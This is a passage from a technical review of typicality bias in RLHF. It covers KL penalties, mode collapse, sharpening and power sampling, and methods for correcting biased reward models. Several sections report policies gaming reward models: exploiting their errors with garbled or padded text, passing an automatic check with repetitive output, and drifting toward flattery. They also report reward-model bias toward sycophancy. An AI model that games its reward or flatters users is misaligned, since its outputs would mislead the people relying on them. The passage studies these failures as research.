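However, training data may not explain the full extent of the repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues credit Hamilton and Mimno with tracing the "Elias" and lighthouse pattern to OLMo 3's training stories. But "Elias" is far rarer in those stories than in the generated ones, so something else must have amplified the pattern.

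Another possible cause is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. Mozo Quesada et al. and Karouzos et al. both cite a 2025 study by Yun et al. that found templates reduce diversity. This complicates many comparisons between base and trained models, because researchers often use a template only with the trained one. Testing the same trained model with and without its template would separate the effect of the template from that of the training.

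In a related test, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety didn't recover, apart from small increases in story writing and instruction following. The reasoning format therefore isn't the main cause of the loss in those models, though the test provides little evidence about templates.

### A shared shift inside the model

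Preference training can also cause a collapse unrelated to typical text. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, without a reference policy, to rank lists of driving decisions by average log-probability per token. On 600 new lists, it ranked the best response first 99.5 percent of the time. Yet almost every text it generated degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token to which the base model had assigned an extremely low probability.

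The cause was a shift in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token. Training moved these states in nearly the same direction for preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the shared movement barely changed it. But the output layer turned that movement into a higher score for one token, which eventually dominated.

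To test this explanation, Li and colleagues added the learned shift to an untrained copy of the base model and reproduced the collapse. Random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse. With the same kind of loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed, though two of them cycled through forms of one word instead of repeating a single token.

This is unlikely to explain ordinary blandness. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but no token took over even after three times the usual amount of training. The tokens that took over under the other loss typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely tokens. Sharpening can't produce that collapse, because an exponent above 1 makes such unlikely tokens even rarer.

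## When is a pull toward typical text useful?

A KL penalty is meant to prevent failures like Llama-2's collapse into "textt". It penalizes the policy for producing text that has a very low probability under πref, even if that text scores well. A pull toward typical text can also raise accuracy on problems with one right answer, even without a reward model.

### Over-optimizing the reward

A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary responses, so its scores are least reliable for text unlike those responses. Training can therefore favor text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

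Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality. As optimization went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fit

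best-of-N sampling: true quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. According to the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 14 percent of that divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits direct methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. More comparisons reduce the problem, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often doesn't address how much divergence a given set of preference data can support.

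Likelihood under πref is a useful check because it doesn't come from the reward model. Suppose a nonsensical response is 100 nats less likely than a sensible one. At a β of 0.001, the nonsensical response must score 0.1 higher before the two become equally likely. A typicality weight α of 0.003, close to the HelpSteer estimate for 200-token responses, would raise the required lead to 0.4. In this example, double counting makes the reward harder to exploit.

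But the extra protection comes from the same reward model that the policy is exploiting. A preference learned from ordinary text may not hold for strange text, and Christian and colleagues found ungrammatical strings with very high rewards. Favoring likely text also doesn't prevent common flaws. Flattery, padding and vague claims are fluent, so a policy can use them to raise its reward without moving far from πref.

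Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that true quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better responses at the same distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model but doesn't steer the policy toward better text.

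### Entropy without a reference policy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether the KL penalty's entropy term is enough to keep training stable. They dropped the reference policy and added only an entropy bonus to the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), with no πref term. Sensible text has no advantage except its reward, and nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones.

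Researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus, all three models over-optimized at that rate. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the smallest did about as well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model with the bonus never beat its fine-tuned starting point, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

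Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts from πref. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away, which pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows as the policy's own probabilities shrink, regardless of where the policy has moved. The pull back toward πref therefore comes from the cross-entropy term.

However, the experiment isn't a clean test of the cross-entropy term. The researchers divided the entropy bonus by the length of the response, but not the KL penalty. For a summary of the maximum length, 53 tokens, their largest entropy weight of 0.5 is about 0.009 per nat, compared with a β of 0.05 for the KL penalty. The runs without a reference policy therefore also had a much weaker entropy term. In addition, each setting had only one run.

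A more informative test reverses the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewards text that is likely under the current policy. Early in training, that policy is still close to πref, so the term acts much like a typicality bias. The reversed term prevented over-optimization in the smallest model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but no weight on it gave stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the text the term treats as typical changes with the policy, while πref stays fixed.

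### Likelihood as the whole reward

In the extreme case, the reward is log πref(y|x) alone, and the optimal policy is proportional to πref(y|x)^(1+1/β). With β = 1/3, the policy raises every response's probability to the fourth power and renormalizes. As β approaches zero, only the most likely response remains.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this process sharpening and uses it to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. Training a model on its own output can make the information it already has easier to reach, but can't add new information. It is easy to compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard.

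Sharpening raises accuracy when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one but less likely than all the wrong ones combined, a situation that *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 30 percent of the time and each of ten wrong solutions 7 percent of the time. Sharpening with an exponent of 4 raises the correct solution's share to 97 percent.

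*Self-Improvement in Language Models* sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but it didn't always beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini on the selected responses raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19 percent on the MATH benchmark, but by only 2 percent on grade-school problems. Sometimes choosing from more samples lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be informative or because the most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

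Rewarding the likelihood of a *known* correct answer is different from rewarding typical text. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) let a model write out its reasoning, replaced its final answer with the correct one, and based the reward on the average probability of that answer's tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for training with a rule-based checker. This reward depends on whether the reasoning makes the correct answer likely, so the reasoning itself can be unusual.

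### Sampling from a sharpened model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of sharpening without any training. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw responses from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power. It writes a draft in blocks, repeatedly picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

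min{1, [p(new)/p(old)]⁴ · q(old|new)/q(new|old)}

where p is the base model's probability and q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. With enough rewrites, the results would follow the sharpened distribution exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single response. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the GRPO models trained on mathematics problems.

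| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

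Power sampling's gains are large, but a low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained on MATH500. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval is a poor measure of power sampling's benefit, because GRPO left Phi-3.5-mini worse than it started. Power sampling also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du report gains on general requests too, with Qwen2.5-7B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rising from 7.1 to 8.6. An LLM judge gave those scores, and such judges tend to favor predictable text, so the gain may partly reflect that bias.

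*Power-SMC* (2026) ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found that these samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Two long drafts can differ by tens of nats in log-probability, so a sampler with an exponent of 4 nearly always keeps the likelier one, and the procedure becomes a search for high-probability text.

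A much simpler search did almost as well as *Power-SMC* on MATH500: Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0 percent with the search and 70.6 percent with *Power-SMC*. Every 64 tokens, the search kept the 4 most likely of 16 partial responses and copied them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) had reported that choosing the most likely of 32 finished responses worked less well than power sampling. The two findings are compatible, because Talwar and colleagues also got lower scores on MATH500, 62.6 to 67.2 percent, when they selected only among finished responses.

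Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.1 to 78.4 percent on MATH500, but the base model collapsed into very short answers, which tend to have a higher total probability. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached that distribution. A reward based on total log-likelihood would create the same pressure toward short answers in RLHF.

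Sharpening helps less on hard problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while a version trained with GRPO reached 84.4. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding, and it raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. The base and GRPO models' top token choices differed at 4 percent of positions, and using the GRPO model's choice at those positions recovered about 90 percent of its gain on AIME. Much of the gain from training therefore came from a small number of choices that the base model ranked lower, and sharpening would make those choices rarer.

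### One attempt or many

Researchers measure how much lost variety hurts reasoning with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability C, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − C)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem 60 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and each problem has one correct and one wrong solution. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing changes the success rates to 84 percent and 0.015 percent. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 35 to 42 percent, but pass@20 falls from 94 to 50 percent because the model now almost never solves the second problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that concentrating on a model's existing answers can't correct its dominant answer to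 a prompt when that answer is wrong.

Power sampling has had mixed effects on pass@k. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, it lowered pass@8 on MATH500 from 81.6 to 80.0 percent. Karan and Du found no loss at large k, where it matched the base model and beat GRPO. Their sampler may have avoided a loss because it doesn't fully sharpen the distribution. Separate runs start from different drafts and can get stuck near them, which preserves variety.

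Mild sharpening can even raise pass@k. When Talwar and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model toward an exponent of 1.5, it solved more problems at large k than the original model, though higher exponents reduced the number again. Sharpening makes a rare correct solution more probable as long as it is already more likely than each wrong one. If the correct solution has a probability of 1 percent and 990 wrong solutions have 0.1 percent each, an exponent of 1.5 raises the correct solution's probability to about 3 percent. The exponents estimated earlier for 200-token responses at common RLHF settings are even lower, at 1.03 to 1.29, so double counting of that size is unlikely to do much harm on reasoning problems like these.

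Methods that combine several attempts can perform worse even when correct solutions become more common. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that power sampling lowered the performance of majority voting among final answers in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

For example, suppose three different solutions lead to the right answer and have a probability of 10 percent each. One wrong solution has 20 percent, and fifty others, all with different answers, have 1 percent each. The right answer wins the vote by 30 to 20 because voting adds up the solutions that agree. Sharpening by squaring the probabilities favors the most likely single solution, so the main wrong answer rises to 53 percent and wins, although the right answer also rises to 40 percent.

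When many responses are equally good, sharpening can't improve accuracy. With the four equally funny coffee jokes, it makes the model repeat itself more often without making the average joke funnier.

### Telling harmless from harmful

A pull toward typical text is harmless when a user needs only one response and more likely responses to the prompt tend to be better. Routine arithmetic and well-known facts usually meet both conditions. The pull is harmful when users benefit from varied responses, as with story ideas or a survey of opinion. It is also harmful when the reference policy rarely gives the best response, as with a hard competition problem.

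Developers can check whether this pull is useful for a task by sampling many responses to each prompt and testing whether the more likely responses to the same prompt are better. If they are no better, sharpening can only reduce variety. If they are better, comparing single-attempt accuracy with pass@k at several exponents shows how much sharpening suits the task.

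## Can the reward be corrected?

If a reward model adds α log πref to the true reward, the obvious repair is to subtract the same amount. With α̂ as an estimate of α, the corrected reward is

r(x,y) − α̂ log πref(y|x)

and the optimal policy becomes

π⋆(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)^(1 + (α − α̂)/β) · exp(rtrue(x,y)/β)

A perfect estimate returns the exponent to 1, so equally good responses keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. No published experiment appears to have tested this correction with a learned reward model, but the formula shows how it could fail.

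### Subtracting too much

When α̂ is larger than α, the exponent drops below 1 and the policy becomes flatter than πref. When α̂ is larger than α + β, the exponent is negative, and the rarer of two equally good responses becomes more probable. In the earlier example of four equally funny jokes, with α and β both at 0.1, an α̂ of 0.1 restores the original 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. An α̂ of 0.2 gives each joke 25 percent, and an α̂ of 0.3 gives 12, 16, 24 and 48 percent.

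Overcorrection looks harmless in the joke example because all four jokes are good. Real prompts also have an enormous number of bad responses, each very unlikely. Suppose a thousand sensible responses share 99.9 percent of the probability under πref, and a trillion garbled ones share the other 0.1 percent. If all responses get equal reward, an exponent of 0.9 raises the garbled share to 1.6 percent, and an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 99.9 percent. With an exponent of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, sensible text would need 1.4 more reward than garbled text to bring the garbled share back to 0.1 percent. A reward model may well score them that far apart, but not reliably when the text is strange.

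The estimate α̂ has to be more precise when β is small. The exponent falls to 0.5 when α̂ is too high by β/2, which is 0.05 at a β of 0.1 but only 0.0005 at a β of 0.001. The HelpSteer estimate for 200-token responses is about 0.003, and it may include credit for clear writing, so subtracting all of it could also penalize clarity. A single α̂ is unlikely to suit every task, since some reward models score likely text higher in chat but lower in reasoning.

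Subtracting total log-likelihood also rewards the policy for writing more. With an α̂ of 0.003 and an average log-likelihood of −1 per token, a 1,000-token response gains 3.0 and a 200-token response gains 0.6. If the reward model actually responds to average likelihood, the longer response gets the extra 2.4 only because of its length. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 2.4 corresponds to a predicted 92 percent chance that raters prefer the longer response.

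A policy can respond strongly to a likelihood term in its reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a term with the opposite sign, adding a bonus for likely text to the reward of responses that passed an automatic check. The bonus was proportional to exp(average log-likelihood per token), computed under the reference policy given the user's request without its extra constraints. Average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while a quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71 to 18 percent.

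The policy had become repetitive because repetitive text is easy to predict. This is unusually direct evidence that a reward for likely text can damage a policy, although the researchers added the bonus deliberately and it may have been much larger than any bias in a real reward model. The automatic check didn't prevent the damage, because repetitive text could pass it.

### Correcting only the correct answers

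Overcorrection does most of its harm by raising rare bad responses. A quality threshold avoids this by limiting the subtraction to responses that are already good. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* does so for verifiable rewards. The modified reward is

r − λ log πbase(y|x) for correct answers

r + μ log πbase(y|x) for wrong answers

where πbase is the model before training and serves as the reference policy, and λ and μ are zero or positive. The optimal policy raises the base probabilities of correct answers to the power 1 − λ/β and those of wrong answers to the power 1 + μ/β.

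Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40 and 10 percent, and a thousand wrong answers share the remaining 50 percent equally. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.2. The table sets μ to zero and compares subtracting λ log πbase from every answer's reward with subtracting it only from correct answers' rewards.

| λ | Split between the two correct answers | Wrong answers, if all get the bonus | Wrong answers, if only correct ones get it |
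|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 67 / 33 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 50 / 50 | 77% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 20 / 80 | 99.9% | 0.03% |

Both methods change the balance between correct answers in the same way, but only the threshold keeps wrong answers rare. The threshold doesn't prevent overcorrection among correct answers, as the last row shows. Setting μ to 0.1 would reduce the combined weight of the wrong answers by a further factor of 45, because each one is so unlikely. The threshold is a deliberate typicality bias, but it removes no useful variety because the variety lost is among wrong answers.

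The tested algorithm replaces πbase in this formula with the policy that generated the current batch, and the paper gives stability as the reason. In an idealized version with μ at zero, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then settles at its original value raised to the power β/(β + λ). With λ equal to β, a ratio of four to one becomes two to one, and no λ, however large, can make the less likely answer the more likely one. That may help explain the stability. Because of the replacement, the experiments tested something closer to an entropy bonus for correct answers than to subtracting a fixed likelihood, though the two are almost the same early in training.

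One test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With λ = 0.03 and μ = 0.01, pass@k was about 4 percent higher than with GRPO at every k shown. On five mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

At 8,192 attempts, the most in the comparison, GRPO's solve rate was 3.8 points below the base model's, while Differential Smoothing's was 1.6 points above it. But GRPO beat Differential Smoothing by up to half a point at 16, 64 and 128 attempts, so the paper's claim of a consistent improvement is too strong.

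The paper also tested an entropy bonus for all answers, right or wrong. The benefit depended on how many different correct solutions a typical problem has:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks aren't many, but their order fits the theory. Spreading probability helps when much of it goes to other correct answers and hurts when most of it goes to mistakes.

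The theorem behind the method is less convincing as printed. Its stated conclusion is that rewarding only correct answers with a bonus can produce a policy at least as accurate and varied as giving the bonus to all answers, under the same limit on distance from the base model. But the paper's measure of variety is *smaller* for more varied policies, and the theorem makes it larger for the policy with the correct-only bonus. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding argument supports the opposite inequality.

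### Making good responses equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues go further and choose rewards that make all good responses equally probable. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a reward threshold τ and an anchor z, which is the response with the highest πref among those that reach the threshold. Responses below τ keep their rewards. Every response at or above τ gets the new reward

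r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log πref(z) − log πref(y)]

Inserting this into the optimal policy cancels πref(y):

πref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = πref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The right side doesn't depend on y, so all responses above the threshold get the same probability. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the answer at 40 percent is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The answer at 10 percent gets a reward of 1 + 0.2 · log 4, or about 1.28. Both answers then have a probability of 49.8 percent, and the wrong answers share the remaining 0.4 percent.

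When all good responses have the same reward, this amounts to Differential Smoothing with λ equal to β, apart from a constant. In an equivalent version for the usual KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues replace πref(y) with πref(z) in the penalty for good responses. The cross-entropy term is then constant across those responses, so it no longer favors likely text, while the entropy term still spreads probability. Unlike methods that add a reward for diversity, this correction needs no measure of how different two responses are.

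MARA also removes the need to estimate α, an advantage that GX-Chen and colleagues don't discuss. Above the threshold, it discards each response's own reward, including any typicality bias. Suppose the four equally funny jokes have a true reward of 1, and α and β are both 0.1. Their biased rewards are 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.77. With the threshold τ at 0.75, all four pass and each gets a probability of 25 percent, instead of the 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent that ordinary training would give.

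The bias still affects which responses pass. With τ at 0.8, the rarest joke fails, although it is as funny as the others. The three that pass get about 33 percent of the probability each, and the rarest falls to 2 percent, less than it would get without MARA. Discarding rewards above the threshold also removes real differences in quality, so an excellent joke gets no more probability than one that barely passes.

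A target policy that gives every acceptable response equal probability favors ideas that can be worded in more ways. If a model can recommend coffee in a million acceptable wordings and tea in a thousand, the target policy recommends coffee 99.9 percent of the time. Long answers usually have far more acceptable wordings than short ones, so the target should also favor length. Training may stop long before reaching this extreme, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

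When the task was to produce 1 or 2 with equal probability, nearly every ordinary run collapsed onto one answer, but many MARA runs came close to an even split. Each answer in this task has essentially one wording, so the problem of counting wordings doesn't arise.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA with a learned reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 WildChat conversations with a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, and set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt from a novelty test and scored them with a different, Gemma-based reward model. MARA modified RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

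| Training | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had higher test rewards and more varied wording than either alternative. However, its advantage over RLOO was only 0.26 distinct answers with the usual penalty, about one standard error, compared with 0.74 with the forward penalty. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, didn't improve under either penalty and stayed below that of the untrained model. This is some evidence that MARA works with a reward model, but it doesn't show that it removed a typicality bias, because nobody measured α.

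A test in drug discovery showed a similar pattern. On one task, at the lower of two thresholds, a model that writes molecules as text found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 with a standard method. However, the MARA molecules were less varied when measured by the number of broad structural groups, with 59 against 67.

### From a checker to a reward model

Both methods depend on knowing which responses are good. An arithmetic checker gives a clear answer, but a reward model gives a continuous score with an arbitrary zero for each prompt. If a developer sets the cutoff at a percentile of a batch that mixes prompts, nearly all responses to one prompt may pass and nearly all responses to another may fail, whatever their quality. A separate percentile cutoff for each prompt avoids this but always accepts some responses, even when all the responses to that prompt are bad.

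Reward models are also poor at ranking competent writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Such models score about 95 percent on RewardBench, which emphasizes factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions. Reward models that write out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8 percent on the same pairs of texts.

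These results support a low threshold. If a reward model can recognize errors but can't rank good stories, a developer loses little by ignoring its ranking of error-free stories. A threshold at an upper percentile relies on that ranking, and so on the distinctions the reward model makes worst.

Odd text that passes the threshold is a more serious risk. Suppose a garbled response is 100 nats less likely than the anchor and the reward model wrongly gives it a high score. At a β of 0.01, MARA raises its reward to 1.0 above the anchor's, which cancels the KL penalty that would otherwise help keep the policy from producing such text.

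Such errors do occur in creative writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds written descriptions of new exploits to training as penalties. By step 15, the list for creative writing included stories with malformed words and stray Chinese characters in English sentences. By step 25, it included stories that ran far past their natural ending. A developer could limit the damage by capping MARA's bonus, but this would make very unusual good responses less probable than other good responses.

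### Repairing the reward model

Another approach is to remove the bias from the reward model itself, so policy training doesn't have to change. Several recent methods do this for features such as length and formatting, but none of the experiments below tested for a general preference for likely text.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind its score. They collect examples with and without an unwanted feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same problem. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h:

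h′ = h − (p · h) p

After this change, moving along p no longer affects the score. Fein and colleagues applied the method to length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position in a list. When five reward models ranked 64 responses to each prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 for general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 for grade-school math. The accuracy of the top-ranked math solutions barely changed, rising from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

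On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with all three corrections combined. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly reduce accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the five best reward models on that benchmark.

The method worked badly for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement lowered the reward models' preference for agreeing with users, whether the users were right or wrong. Fein and colleagues expect preferences for particular models' styles to be hard to correct this way too, though their main results don't include an attempt to remove them. A general preference for likely text could be just as hard to isolate, because likely text is often also clearer or more accurate.

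In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with an unwanted feature, then hold each one at its median value whenever the reward model scores a response. They correct for five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The method needs only one number per response for each feature, so log πref(y|x) could be added as a sixth feature without any other change.

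The results are mixed. Shinoda and colleagues used two small reward models to label training pairs for DPO. Correcting the 2-billion-parameter reward model raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of a Llama 3 model trained on its labels from 37.5 to 41.9 percent, slightly above the 40.6 percent for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Correcting the larger of the two small reward models raised the win rate from 37.8 to 39.5 percent. But that reward model chose the longer response 63 percent of the time both before and after the correction, so it's unclear whether less bias caused the improvement.

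Retraining with altered examples can address biases that nobody listed in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to describe what a reward model favors. They then tested each description by rewriting responses. If the description is accurate, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its reward.

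He et al. used 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model to identify six likely biases: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details, unrequested additions, overly firm advice and precise statements of uncertainty. They then had GPT-4o add one of these features to the rejected responses in ordinary preference data, and retrained reward models to still prefer the chosen responses.

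| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before / general data / altered data | JudgeBiasBench: before / general data / altered data |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 |

The comparison with an equal amount of general preference data shows how much of the gain comes from extra training. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, general data alone accounts for 60 to 71 percent of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the altered examples contribute most of the gain for the first two models. The third model was already stronger and improved little on either test.

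Typicality was not among the six biases. The closest was polished language, but He and colleagues' example changes "You can expect" to "You may anticipate", which is probably less common. The absence of typicality from the list is only weak evidence that reward models lack this bias, because padding or a confident tone is easy to describe in a written explanation, while a slight difference in probability between two phrases is hard to see by reading.

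*BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the reward model's final scoring layer and selects which corrections to apply for each new dataset. This would suit a typicality bias that varies between chat and reasoning. However, the method works from a predefined set of attributes, so a developer would first have to define typicality and add it to the set.

### Changing the comparisons

Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the bias if raters cause it. Better data would have to change which pairs the reward model is trained on or how it learns from them.

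In their analysis of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly, so any remaining bias comes from the comparisons. Whether the reward favors agreement then depends on how raters choose between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, and on how much weight training gives each such pair. For typicality, the corresponding pairs would each contain a predictable response and an unusual one. Careful labels on pairs of equally predictable responses would therefore do little to reduce the bias.

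One option is to add pairs of responses with the same content but differently predictable wording, and to label each pair a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tie pushes the two rewards together. These pairs would be hard to write, because a language model asked for unusual wording may produce something awkward, and the reward model would then learn to ignore awkwardness too. People would need to confirm that the two versions are equally good, and they may share the bias the ties are meant to correct.

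Another option is to give likelihood its own term during reward training:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( s(x,y₁) − s(x,y₂) + a [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] )

Here, s is the reward model's output, ℓ is the response's log-likelihood, and a is a learned weight. After training, the developer would drop the last term and use only s as the reward. A 2024 method called ODIN similarly separates length from the rest of the reward.

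But the equation alone can't separate likelihood from quality. Adding kℓ to s and subtracting k from a leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well whether the bias is attributed to a or to s. Forcing s to be uncorrelated with ℓ would give a unique solution, but it would also remove from s any real quality that tends to accompany likely text. The developer needs outside information, such as pairs that people have carefully matched for quality.

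Checking whether a correction worked is difficult too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made responses shorter during GRPO, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to a new bias can give identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows every response's true reward. The differences appear only on the responses that a policy produces as it learns. A reward model whose scores no longer correlate with likelihood on a benchmark could therefore still reward repetitive or garbled text during training, and a developer would have to train a policy with it to find out.

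## Can the penalty or the training objective be changed?

A developer who can't remove a typicality bias from the reward can try to cancel it elsewhere in the objective. One way is to give the two halves of the KL penalty separate weights, b for the cross-entropy term and h for the entropy term. With the biased reward rtrue + α log πref, the optimal policy becomes

π⋆(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)^((α+b)/h) · exp(rtrue(x,y)/h)

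The ordinary penalty sets both weights to β. Raising only h, from β to α + β, brings the exponent on πref back to 1:

π⋆(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) · exp(rtrue(x,y)/(α+β))

This is the policy that an unbiased reward would produce under an ordinary KL penalty of strength α + β. Equally good responses return to their reference proportions, but a response that is D nats less likely than another under the reference model still needs a lead of (α + b)D in true reward to become equally likely. The entropy weight h doesn't affect this lead, because more entropy moves probabilities closer together without changing their order.

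Lowering b by α also restores the exponent to 1, and it reduces the lead as well. It is the same correction as subtracting α log πref from the reward, with the same risk of subtracting too much. The table applies these changes to the four equally funny jokes, with α = 0.1.

| Weights | Exponent on πref | Share of each joke (%) | Lead needed at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1, h = 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 2 | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3 | 1.0 |
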